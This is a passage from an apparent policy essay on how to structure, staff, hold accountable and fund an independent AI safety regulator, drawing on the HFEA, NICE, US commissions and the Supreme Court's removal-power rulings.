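British legislators have already divided decisions this way on a subject that raises deep moral disagreement. In a 1990 Act, Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Parliament set the main moral limits itself. The law bars researchers from studying an embryo beyond 14 days and clinics from selecting a child's sex for social reasons. Within those limits, the HFEA decides who gets a licence.

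Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose 1984 report proposed the 14-day rule, defended it partly on the grounds that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). People who would never agree on the moral status of an embryo could agree on whether a laboratory had broken the rule. The computing threshold in Biden's executive order was also easy to check, but both rules were only loosely connected to what people were worried about.

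Parliament also limited the experts' share of the seats. Under *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the Act that covers membership, nobody who has ever been a doctor, worked with embryos or funded embryo research may be chair or deputy chair. Such people must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats. A member with an interest in a licence must not take part in the decision, which is void if she does.

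The arrangement has lasted through three changes of governing party. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, reports incidents in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 treatment, storage or donation cycles in 2024–25. Many patients and researchers seem content with a regime that allows a lot within strictly enforced limits.

But Parliament is slow to change the limits it sets. It has substantially updated the Act only once, in 2008. The HFEA recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but it had no power to change the limit itself. PoliticsHome reported that the government had not formally responded to the wider reforms the HFEA proposed in 2023. Meanwhile, companies have begun to arrange much of a patient's treatment online, which the HFEA has no power to regulate, and one of them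 closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA also cannot fine a clinic. It can suspend or remove the clinic's licence, but that hurts patients in the middle of treatment. An AI regulator whose only penalty was to block a model would face a similar problem.

Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records peers disagreeing about the HFEA itself. Baroness Deech, who once chaired it, wanted a select committee to modernise the law. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, called the regulator "no longer fit for purpose". He said inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed, and he blamed jealous inspectors from private practice. This is only his account, but a lay majority on the board cannot prevent rivalry among the specialists who carry out inspections, and AI testers will often come from companies that compete with the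 one they are testing.

The public may help Parliament with the 14-day rule. In February 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced that more than 100 people from across the country would study the question and discuss the options. A legislature could ask a similar group what risk from AI its members would accept, as long as the legislature did not treat the answer as binding.

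### NICE and the price of a year of life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, used to make a much larger value choice on its own. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in perfect health. Until spring 2026, as NICE explains, it normally expected a medicine to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added. A new drug that cost £16,000 more than existing care and added half a QALY would come to £32,000 per QALY, just above that range. Doctors and economists can estimate the health gain, but they cannot prove that it is worth less than £16,000, which the health service could spend on other patients.

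NICE dealt with this by publishing the principles behind its decisions. From 2002 it also consulted a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public on questions such as whether a patient's age should count, though NICE still made the decisions. Patients who were denied a treatment could see which values had counted against them, but voters had no direct way to change the figure.

Ministers gained that power on 24 March 2026, when regulations from the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) came into force. The range was due to rise to £25,000–£35,000 in April, which would cover the drug in the example. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) argues that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the government took over the goal but not the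 instruments, since NICE keeps control of its other methods and Pulse reports that ministers still cannot direct the substance of its guidance.

That division of labour is reasonable, and the critics' better arguments are about how and why ministers made it. Ministers had agreed to raise spending on new medicines by 25% in a deal with the United States. Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong* (2026) warns that the money will come out of existing care and prevention. The New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026), written by opponents, complains that the government released the text just before a holiday weekend and allowed no debate or vote. Andrew Lansley, a former Conservative health secretary, argued that the regulations appeared to conflict with a 2012 Act, according to Euro Connect News' *MPs oppose Wes Streeting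 power to say what NHS pays for drugs* (2026). Pharmacy Business reports that two campaign groups threatened to take the government to court.

The government had consulted beforehand, and 203 people and organisations replied. About 76% opposed its plan to drop NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers order. Of the businesses that replied, 62% opposed limiting the ministers' power to the threshold, and supporters of a wider power thought it could make Britain a more attractive market. Companies that expect to benefit from lobbying may prefer a minister to an expert committee, and AI developers could prefer one for the same reason.

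For AI, when the acceptable risk level is set matters more than who sets it. A legislature is making policy if it sets the level before anyone knows which company will benefit. But a minister who changes the level in the week that a favoured model fails its tests is deciding one company's case, even if the change is legally classed as policy. A six-month delay before any change takes effect would make that kind of intervention much harder.

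### Means of accountability

After delegating a decision, legislators need ways to catch officials who misuse their authority. Each of these gives someone power over the independent body, and whoever holds that power can misuse it too.

A **written mandate** stops officials from adopting their own causes. Tucker points out that it also limits what a president can gain by appointing friends, because they inherit a specific objective. The law that governs the US Securities and Exchange Commission does this badly, because it lists investor protection, orderly markets and help for companies raising capital without ranking them. In 2018 Tucker noted that Trump's chosen chair planned to emphasise the last. He makes a similar complaint about Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in Prospect's *Can it be right that Ofcom is so very powerful*. An AI law that listed "safety and innovation" as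 its aims would have the same fault. Tucker would rank the aims, so that officials turn to the second only after meeting the first. A mandate takes away the body's goal independence, and a narrow one can leave it unable to deal with new problems. The HFEA's Act does not specifically mention patients, which makes it harder for the HFEA to act when clinics sell them doubtful extras.

**Published reasons** expose favouritism. If a regulator blocks one model and allows a similar one, rivals and journalists can compare the explanations, which nobody could do when the Commerce Department shut off Fable. Tucker also wants officials to publish in advance how they plan to use their discretion. Publication takes time, but it reduces independence very little and may increase it, since a minister's private request is awkward to write up as a technical finding.

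**Court review** protects companies and the public from decisions that break the law or have no basis in evidence. Tucker thinks judges should ask only whether a well-designed agency acted unreasonably. If basic rights are at stake, they should also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Closer review than that can move the decision to judges, who are also unelected. He notes that American judges changed the direction of competition policy by adopting a different school of economics, without any vote in Congress. Delay is a special problem with AI. If a court suspends a block on a model's release and the developer publishes the weights, winning the case a year later will not help the regulator. If the block stays in force for that year, the developer loses most of the model's value even if it wins. A court would therefore need to rule within weeks.

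**Legislative hearings** make it harder for officials to hide failures or drift from their task. Debelle says the Bank of England's leaders regularly answer questions from a parliamentary committee, and he wants them held to account only for the goals they have been given. Hearings threaten independence when legislators use them to press for a particular result in a particular case. Secrecy can also make hearings useless. Bank supervisors cannot reveal the state of a bank, so legislators often learn of a mistake only after the bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. AI testers also handle company secrets, so some hearings would have to be closed to the public, and the legislators would need their own technical staff.

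A **public override** lets elected politicians openly reverse a single decision, which protects the country if the independent body becomes far too strict. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the central bank but suffers a penalty for doing so. In the model, the government never needs to overrule the bank, because the threat makes the bank respond more strongly to large shocks.

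Overriding the regulator must do the government enough political damage to deter it from reversing deserved blocks, but not so much that it leaves mistaken ones in place. In the earlier example, the developer's neglected safety work would do 8 in harm, and the government loses 10 when a regulator blocks a finished model. Overriding a deserved block gains the government 2, because it avoids the loss of 10 but accepts the harm of 8. Overriding a mistaken block on a safe model gains it the full 10. If an override does the government 5 in damage through embarrassment and lost votes, it will leave the deserved block alone and reverse the mistaken one. Any damage between 2 and 10 has this effect, provided that ministers can tell which kind of block they are looking at.

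To deter politicians from overriding the experts, Tucker would write the override power into statute and make politicians disclose each use to the legislature and the public. According to The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, he wants their objections to take the form of highly visible confrontations. In the United States, this deterrent may now be almost absent, because a president who can dismiss the official in charge does not need to override anybody in public. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, writes that the ruling eliminated the option of an independent federal agency.

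**Expiry dates** prevent a body from outliving its purpose and force legislators to reconsider old rules. The HFEA still regulates as it did in 1990, and a deadline might have made Parliament act sooner. But officials whose agency will expire in six months have good reason to please whoever controls the renewal vote. Opponents can also abolish an agency by letting it expire, which is easy in a legislature as slow as Congress. It would be safer to keep the agency permanent and let its risk limits and test requirements expire every two or three years.

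**Emergency powers** let officials act fast without improvising. Tucker wants the law to specify in advance what happens when officials reach the limits of their powers in a disaster. Elected politicians may then extend those powers temporarily, and officials should consult them before using an existing power in an unforeseen way. No one may suspend the body's independence without a formal and public legal measure. For AI, the law might let the regulator order any model offline for two weeks, with the order lapsing unless the legislature renewed it. The time limit would stop officials from turning a scare into a permanent pause. The power to declare an emergency is a danger to the body's independence, since a president who held it alone might use it often.

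### The objection that nobody elected the experts

Some people would accept all of these safeguards and still deny that a few unelected experts have the right to make decisions this large. A block on a frontier model could even affect the balance of power between countries. Tucker shares much of this worry. He argues that voters can remove a government that fails and keep trusting the system, but they cannot vote out unelected officials, whose failures may therefore slowly erode trust in government as a whole.

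Debelle finds the complaint about unelected bureaucrats misplaced, since public servants in many fields carry out goals set by politicians. That is a good defence of a testing laboratory, but a weaker one of a regulator that can block models, because few public servants make single decisions of that size. The defence also requires a clearer line between goals and means than there is. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker writes that only politics can determine what counts as politics. Legislators therefore have to draw the line between goals and means themselves, after a public argument, and remain free to move it.

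Another reply is that the chief executives who make these decisions now are also unelected, and they profit from releasing models. In August 2024 an American campaign group drove a billboard that read "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam" around the Democratic convention. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024) explains that the group wanted a federal agency under congressional oversight to make these decisions instead of a handful of chief executives. This reply favors experts over the companies but not over Congress, which has a better claim to decide than any expert, though it cannot test a model itself.

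The best defence of delegating to experts is that legislators can take back the authority they give. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation works because legislators or voters can monitor the people they appoint, assess their performance and revoke their powers. It doubts that they could still do this with AI systems that understood them far better than they understood the systems. Human experts raise a milder form of the problem. A committee that cannot follow a safety report can legally reject its conclusions but has no good way to know when it should. This will get worse as testers use AI to run and grade their tests.

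So the objection is decisive against experts who order a general pause or choose the acceptable level of risk, but it has little force against experts who measure what a model can do. Its force against experts who block a model depends on what the legislature voted for. An official who blocks a model for exceeding a limit in the statute can point to that vote. If the statute says only that models must be "safe", the official has chosen the limit herself, and the company can fairly question her authority to do so.

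## Appointing and removing the people in charge

An official may hesitate to block a frontier model if the president can fire her for it. The US Congress used to guard against this with rules on who could sit on a commission, how long members served, and when the president could dismiss them. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the rule on dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for every regulator that can punish companies. The rules on membership and length of service are much weaker without it.

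### How the rules work together

The president nominates each member of a typical commission and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee, so neither can fill a seat alone. No more than a bare majority of members may come from one party. Members serve fixed terms that end in different years, and the president can remove them only for cause.

Each rule makes up for a weakness in another. Senators can reject an unqualified nominee, but they are less willing to do so when the president leads their own party. The party limit still reserves a couple of seats for people outside that party, who can read the files and publish a dissent. Staggered ten-year terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once, but only if for-cause protection stops the president from firing members at will.

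Suppose an AI commission has five seats and ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years. Only two seats open during a four-year presidency, so a president can't appoint a majority just by waiting for terms to end. A president who wins re-election can fill a third seat, and so reach a majority, in the fifth or sixth year. But a president who can dismiss members at will can empty all five seats on the first day.

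The average number of seats that open in four years is 4 × number of seats ÷ length of term in years. Existing commissions vary a good deal.

| Body | Seats | Term (years) | Seats that open in four years | Majority by expiry alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission in the example | 5 | 10 | 2 | No |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 | 2 | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 | About 3 | Often |
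| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

An AI law that copied the NRC's five-year terms would let every president appoint a majority of the body's members by the end of the president's third year, without firing anyone.

These figures count only a president's own appointees, but his party may gain a majority sooner. A Republican who inherits three Democrats and two Republicans needs only one Democrat's term to end. Members also leave early, and FTC chairs customarily resign when the other party wins the White House, as Lina Khan did in 2025. The president can name a new chair from the sitting members on his first day. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, its members elected their own chair, and an AI law could let members do the same.

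A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. James Madison saw this as an advantage. In 1789 he proposed a fixed, renewable term for the Comptroller of the Treasury, which would make the Comptroller depend on the Senate for reappointment and on the president throughout. A single long term removes this incentive, but the commission then loses members just as they have become good at the job.

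### A dismissal at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, is one of the closest existing models for an AI safety regulator. On June 13, 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired it under Joe Biden and whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed a president to remove him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals.

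Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Hanson's removal turned a three-to-two Democratic majority into a tie.

There is no public evidence that Trump fired him over a particular safety decision, and faster licensing may be good policy, since critics had long complained that the NRC was too slow. But the four remaining members had now seen that they could be fired too. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the Federal Reserve, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and that knowledge would weigh on his decisions about what to say and how to vote. Reactor inspectors' findings go through people in the same position, and AI testers' findings would too.

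### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The US Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed, but the only way it provides to remove them is impeachment. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* that President Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. Much of the opinion treated dismissal as part of the president's executive power.

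Nine years later the Court limited that principle. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power. They considered its work "quasi-legislative", because it helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and "quasi-judicial", because it helped courts by hearing cases.

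For-cause protection shields whoever holds the seat, including someone too friendly with the industry. Humphrey himself was an unlikely example of an expert official. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote separately, recalls that Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close connections with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated.

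Congress relied on the 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, to create dozens of commissions, but the Court gradually undermined its reasoning. In 1976 the justices said that suing people for breaking the law was an executive task, and in 1983 they said the same of writing rules under powers delegated by Congress. By 1988 they accepted that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as partly executive, but in the same case they upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. In 2010 they rejected two layers of job protection for a board's members, and in 2020 they let the president fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They ruled similarly on the housing finance regulator in 2021, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Each time the Court left the 1935 decision standing but declined to extend it.

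Trump forced the courts to address the question in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of no wrongdoing and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants executive power to one person, the president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and cannot answer for what they do unless he can remove them. Roberts found support in the First Congress. In 1789, while setting up the first departments, the House deleted a clause that said the president could remove the foreign secretary, because critics of the clause thought it would appear to grant a power he already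 had.

Roberts then considered the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies in its own hearings, and sue on behalf of the United States. He regarded all of these as executive powers, which Congress cannot take away from the president by giving them to a commission. He wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court overruled it.

The reasoning applies well beyond the FTC. According to Roberts, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A regulator that fined an AI company or blocked its model would be doing that. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally precarious, and the dissenters list the NRC among those affected.

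Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that when the Constitution is silent, Congress may decide, because Congress creates the offices. She added that the power to appoint does not imply an unlimited power to dismiss, since the president shares appointments with the Senate. Congress had been creating commissions like the FTC since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. Presidents still had plenty of influence through the choice of chair and the budget, and could remove members who neglected their duties.

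Roberts answered that this approach had no limit, because Congress could then put the Commerce Department, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control. Sotomayor replied to a similar example, the Environmental Protection Agency, by pointing out that Congress had been free to do this for nearly a century and hadn't. Historians will keep arguing about 1789, but the practical part of her dissent is harder to dispute, because the FTC illustrates it. The law still limits each party to three of the commission's five seats, but Trump made the commission all-Republican by firing the Democrats and leaving their seats empty.

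### The case for a single responsible person

The majority's constitutional argument is partly about democracy, and supporters of an independent AI body should take that part seriously. Alexander Hamilton wrote that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Suppose an independent commission approves a model and criminals use it to shut down hospitals. The president can say he had no control over the decision, senators can say they only confirmed the members, and two members can say the other three outvoted them. If the commission answers to the president, voters know to hold the president responsible.

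One merit of the June order that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline was that it was clear which administration was responsible, even though people argued about officials' reasons.

Protecting an agency from the president doesn't protect it from politics. Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later joined the Court and dissented from his opinion. She had observed that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. A commissioner whom the president cannot fire may still worry about the committee chair who controls her budget. Gorsuch added that expert policymaking almost always involves trade-offs between values.

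But voters can punish a president only if they learn what happened, care more about it than about everything else on the ballot, and get another chance to vote. A president in his second term cannot run again. In the Fable case voters knew who had acted but not why. Losing an election is also a late penalty for a mistake that has already killed people, and a president who fears losing may choose what looks good before November. Sotomayor wrote that accountability is one constitutional value among several, along with stability and impartial administration. The argument for presidential control is therefore stronger for decisions about acceptable risk than for tests of what a model can do.

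Gorsuch himself worried about the ruling's effects. Congress gave commissions enormous powers assuming the president would not control them, and now he does. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution for breaking a third's rules. A new commission under the president would add to the pressure he can already put on an AI developer through contracts and export licences.

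### Why the Federal Reserve's exception probably won't help

On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Lower courts had let her keep working during the challenge, and the government had asked the justices to suspend that order.

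The majority decided the case on a narrow ground. Cook had a fixed term and the law allowed removal only "for cause", so she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Trump had given her none of these. Roberts also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review a president's reasons. A valid cause must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and a president may not cite one merely to get a more agreeable replacement.

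Even the Fed's protection has gaps. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would be sufficient cause if true. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) warns that a future president might find a trivial offence, hold a hearing run by loyalists and fire a governor over policy. It blames Congress for never defining "cause" or setting out how to judge it. Legislators who can still grant for-cause protection, for example in other countries, should list the permitted causes and name somebody other than the accuser to judge the evidence.

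Roberts used history to explain why the Fed could keep a protection that the FTC had just lost. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. Brookings notes that the president could appoint only a fifth of the directors. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians and that the Fed continues their tradition.

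Brookings calls this history superficial, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The Fed also supervises banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the work that made the FTC an executive agency. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, saying that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy.

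Supporters of an AI commission could try to use either argument. They might say that the founders knew some decisions go badly when politicians interfere, and that this principle extends beyond money. Sotomayor asked why it should apply only to monetary policy. Supporters could also say that political control of frontier AI might disrupt markets as much as political control of interest rates.

The first argument is harder to make for AI because nobody in 1791 regulated anything like it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for a founding-era parallel before they allow another exception. Kavanaugh's argument depended partly on a long-settled understanding that the Fed was independent, and a new commission would have no such history. Even if all three *Slaughter* dissenters supported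 an exception, it would still need two votes from the majority. Congress could not solve the problem by putting the AI regulator inside the Fed, because the Court let the president fire the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is legally part of the Federal Reserve System.

### What Congress can still do

Congress probably cannot stop a president from firing the heads of an AI regulator, but it can reduce what the president gains by firing them. A body outside the federal government might avoid the problem altogether, and so might protections for career staff, if the courts don't strike them down. The remaining tools that apply to the commissioners themselves all make it harder for the commission to act.

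**Senate consent** works best alongside a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a decision. Suppose an AI commission has five seats and a quorum of four. If the president fires two members who disagree with him, the other three cannot make decisions until the Senate confirms a replacement. Senators can refuse to confirm anyone until he nominates somebody they trust. Without a quorum rule, their refusal would matter much less, because the three loyal members could keep making decisions.

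A commission may stop working for months if it has too few members for a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Senators who dislike the regulator can also leave it without a quorum by refusing to confirm every nominee.

**Requiring a supermajority vote** gives the minority party a say. If no more than three of five members may belong to the president's party and every major decision needs four votes, at least one member from outside that party must agree. The Federal Election Commission has a similar rule and is notorious for deadlock. It has six members, at most three from each party, and most decisions need four votes. An AI commission might deadlock less if its members disagreed more over tests than along party lines, but the dispute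 over "woke AI" suggests that technical votes could quickly become partisan.

The president can also fire the outsider. That leaves three loyal members, one short of the four votes needed, so he gains no new power to act. But a president who dislikes regulation may not want that power. If developers can release a model unless the commission blocks it, he can end regulation by firing two people and nominating nobody. He can therefore disable the commission even though quorums and supermajorities prevent him from misusing it.

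Congress could reverse this by requiring approval before release. A paralysed commission would then hold up every new model, and the companies would press the president to fill the seats. That might work very well, since he cannot easily ignore them. But developers would suffer for a quarrel between politicians, and the country might wait months for a model that everyone agreed was safe. A president could also keep the commission paralysed to hurt a company he disliked. Any such law would need a fallback for long vacancies, such as letting a court approve a model on the evidence of outside testers.

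**Procedural duties**, such as inviting comments on a draft rule and publishing reasons that a court can review, bind a president's loyal appointee as much as anyone else. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of this kind. But consulting on an important rule often takes a year or more, by which time the models it was written for may be obsolete. An emergency exception would allow faster rulemaking, but a president could abuse it.

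Congress should also be careful about granting powers it may want back. Gorsuch points out that legislators can delegate a power by simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to recover it, because the president can veto a repeal. If the power had an expiry date, the president would need Congress to renew it, though a deadlocked Congress might let it lapse.

**A body without executive power** may be the only kind of federal body whose leaders can still have full for-cause protection. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An evaluator that tested models and reported to Congress would have a good chance of qualifying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already has a head who serves a 15-year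 term and whom the president cannot fire.

Such an evaluator could publish test results quickly, since it would need no quorum or public consultation. Acting on them would take longer. The evaluator could not block a model, fine a company or sue one that refused to cooperate, so it would have to persuade Congress, which is slow, or an agency under the president's control. It would also depend on Congress much as a regulator depends on the president. For example, a committee chair with a large AI developer in his state might want to soften a report.

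Specialised courts are another possibility. The justices left open whether judges of bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their job protection. Congress might therefore require a regulator under the president to get an AI court's approval before blocking a model. The court could stop a president from blocking a model out of spite, but it couldn't make him seek a block when his own testers had found a danger, and a hearing might take too long in an emergency.

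### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposed a new regulator at the height of the debate in Congress. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) suggests five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. The commission would publish a report on AI risks within 90 days of being created, perhaps with a classified version. It could investigate companies, require regular disclosures, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Its rules would generally have to take account of costs and benefits, and courts could review both the rules and the penalties. Sunstein was undecided on whether the commission should license models, and he called all his notes preliminary.

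Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent, but doubts that Congress still has the authority to do it because of the powers he wants the commission to have. The Court's decision in *Slaughter* relied on the powers to write rules and punish companies, so the president must be able to control any commission strong enough to worry AI developers. Sunstein would also have the commission consult the secretaries of defence and state in some cases. That is sensible for a technology with military uses, but it gives the White House more ways to influence a decision without threatening to dismiss anyone.

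Sunstein proposes that the president publicly promise to respect for-cause protection even though the law does not require it. He acknowledges that no court would enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important.

Some evidence suggests that unwritten protection from removal can last. Gorsuch notes that the statute never formally protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that they were generally independent anyway. For decades, presidents behaved as if they could not fire them. A public pledge might create a similar expectation, and journalists could easily report it if a president broke the pledge. In the earlier example, a government gained 2 by overriding a deserved block on a model, so a pledge would hold if the embarrassment and lost support from breaking it outweighed that gain for the president.

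In 2025, however, Trump dismissed dozens of officials protected by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. A president willing to test a written protection in court is unlikely to feel bound by a promise that no court can enforce. A successor would not have made the promise, so an AI company planning several years ahead could rely on it only until the next inauguration.

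Senators could make the promise somewhat stronger by refusing to confirm any members until the president had made it, and by asking each new president to repeat it before they confirmed his first nominee. If a president broke the promise by firing members, senators could reject his replacements. With a quorum of four, the commission could not act if too many seats stayed empty. That threat would restrain a president who wanted to use the commission, but it might not deter one who wanted it closed.

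## Who pays for the body

Every source of money gives somebody a way to put pressure on the body, though some people can use it within weeks and others need years. A president can keep a commission's members in office but leave them without enough money to test anything. Companies can also leave an evaluator short of money if it depends on their fees.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | What it rewards |
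|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, or officials who spend less than it allows | Within a year | Pleasing whoever writes the next budget |
| Multi-year appropriation | The legislature, or ministers if the plan is not binding | At the next renewal, or sooner | Frankness at first, caution as renewal approaches |
| Compulsory industry levy | The legislature, by changing the law | Usually a year or more | Keeping the industry prosperous, if the levy follows its revenue |
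| Fee from the company under review | That company, if it can choose its reviewer | At the next contract | Lenient or quick reviews |
| Philanthropy | The donor | When the grant ends | Work that the donor likes |
| Endowment | Almost nobody, once the donor has given it | Slowly, through bad investments | Nothing in particular, including good work |

### Budgets that politicians set

Congress funds CAISI, the American evaluator, through yearly appropriations. For fiscal 2026 it allotted "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but only "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. "Up to" sets a maximum, so officials could have spent much less on CAISI and still complied.

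NIST's own budget is hard to predict. The administration asked for $831.9 million for fiscal 2026, according to NIST (2025), and Congress provided $1,847.1 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663.2 million of that total went to projects that members of Congress picked. Without those projects, NIST received $1,183.9 million, which is closer to the request. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $854 million, 28% less than that. Managers who hire engineers when the budget is generous may have to dismiss them a year later.

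The same request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Part of the money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological dangers. But the stated aims also include the "global adoption of American AI" and the study of advanced Chinese models. If the centre wanted another increase the following year, it would have a reason to look harder for flaws in Chinese models than in American ones.

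On November 12, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap that continues roughly the previous year's spending, so an agency can't grow even if most members want it to.

Many House members want the American centre to grow. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put it into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and the appropriations committees would still decide each year how much to provide. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the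 amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), other House members urged the appropriators to prioritise NIST's AI work.

OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, the Associated Press reported via ABC News. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, but an evaluator whose budget grows with a company's support has a reason not to embarrass that company.

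Britain plans its funding further ahead. Its science department, DSIT (2025), set out £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 for the AI Security Institute, the government's evaluator. That was slightly less than the £66 million planned for 2025/26 and was meant to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, this would bring the institute to £100 million a year and widen its lead over the American centre.

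A British evaluator can offer an engineer a job for several years with some confidence, which matters when companies are trying to hire the same person. But DSIT describes its figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that "is not delivering the outcomes expected". This is sensible budgeting, but it also lets a minister who dislikes a test result cut the institute's budget by calling the work poor value.

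Multi-year funding is safer when the legislature writes it into law. The Senate draft would let the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. Congress could do the same for the AI centre, but its leaders would still have to worry about the next renewal.

### Fees from the company under review

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower chooses the agency and pays for the rating, so an agency known for harsh ratings may lose customers to a more lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues call this model the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators, and note that it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

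*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies which suggest that rating agencies' commercial interests affected their ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complicated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but it is hard to see why the business at stake would matter if the agencies were considering only the debt.

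In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge borrowers upfront. A borrower could no longer refuse to pay after seeing a bad grade, but it could still choose another agency next time.

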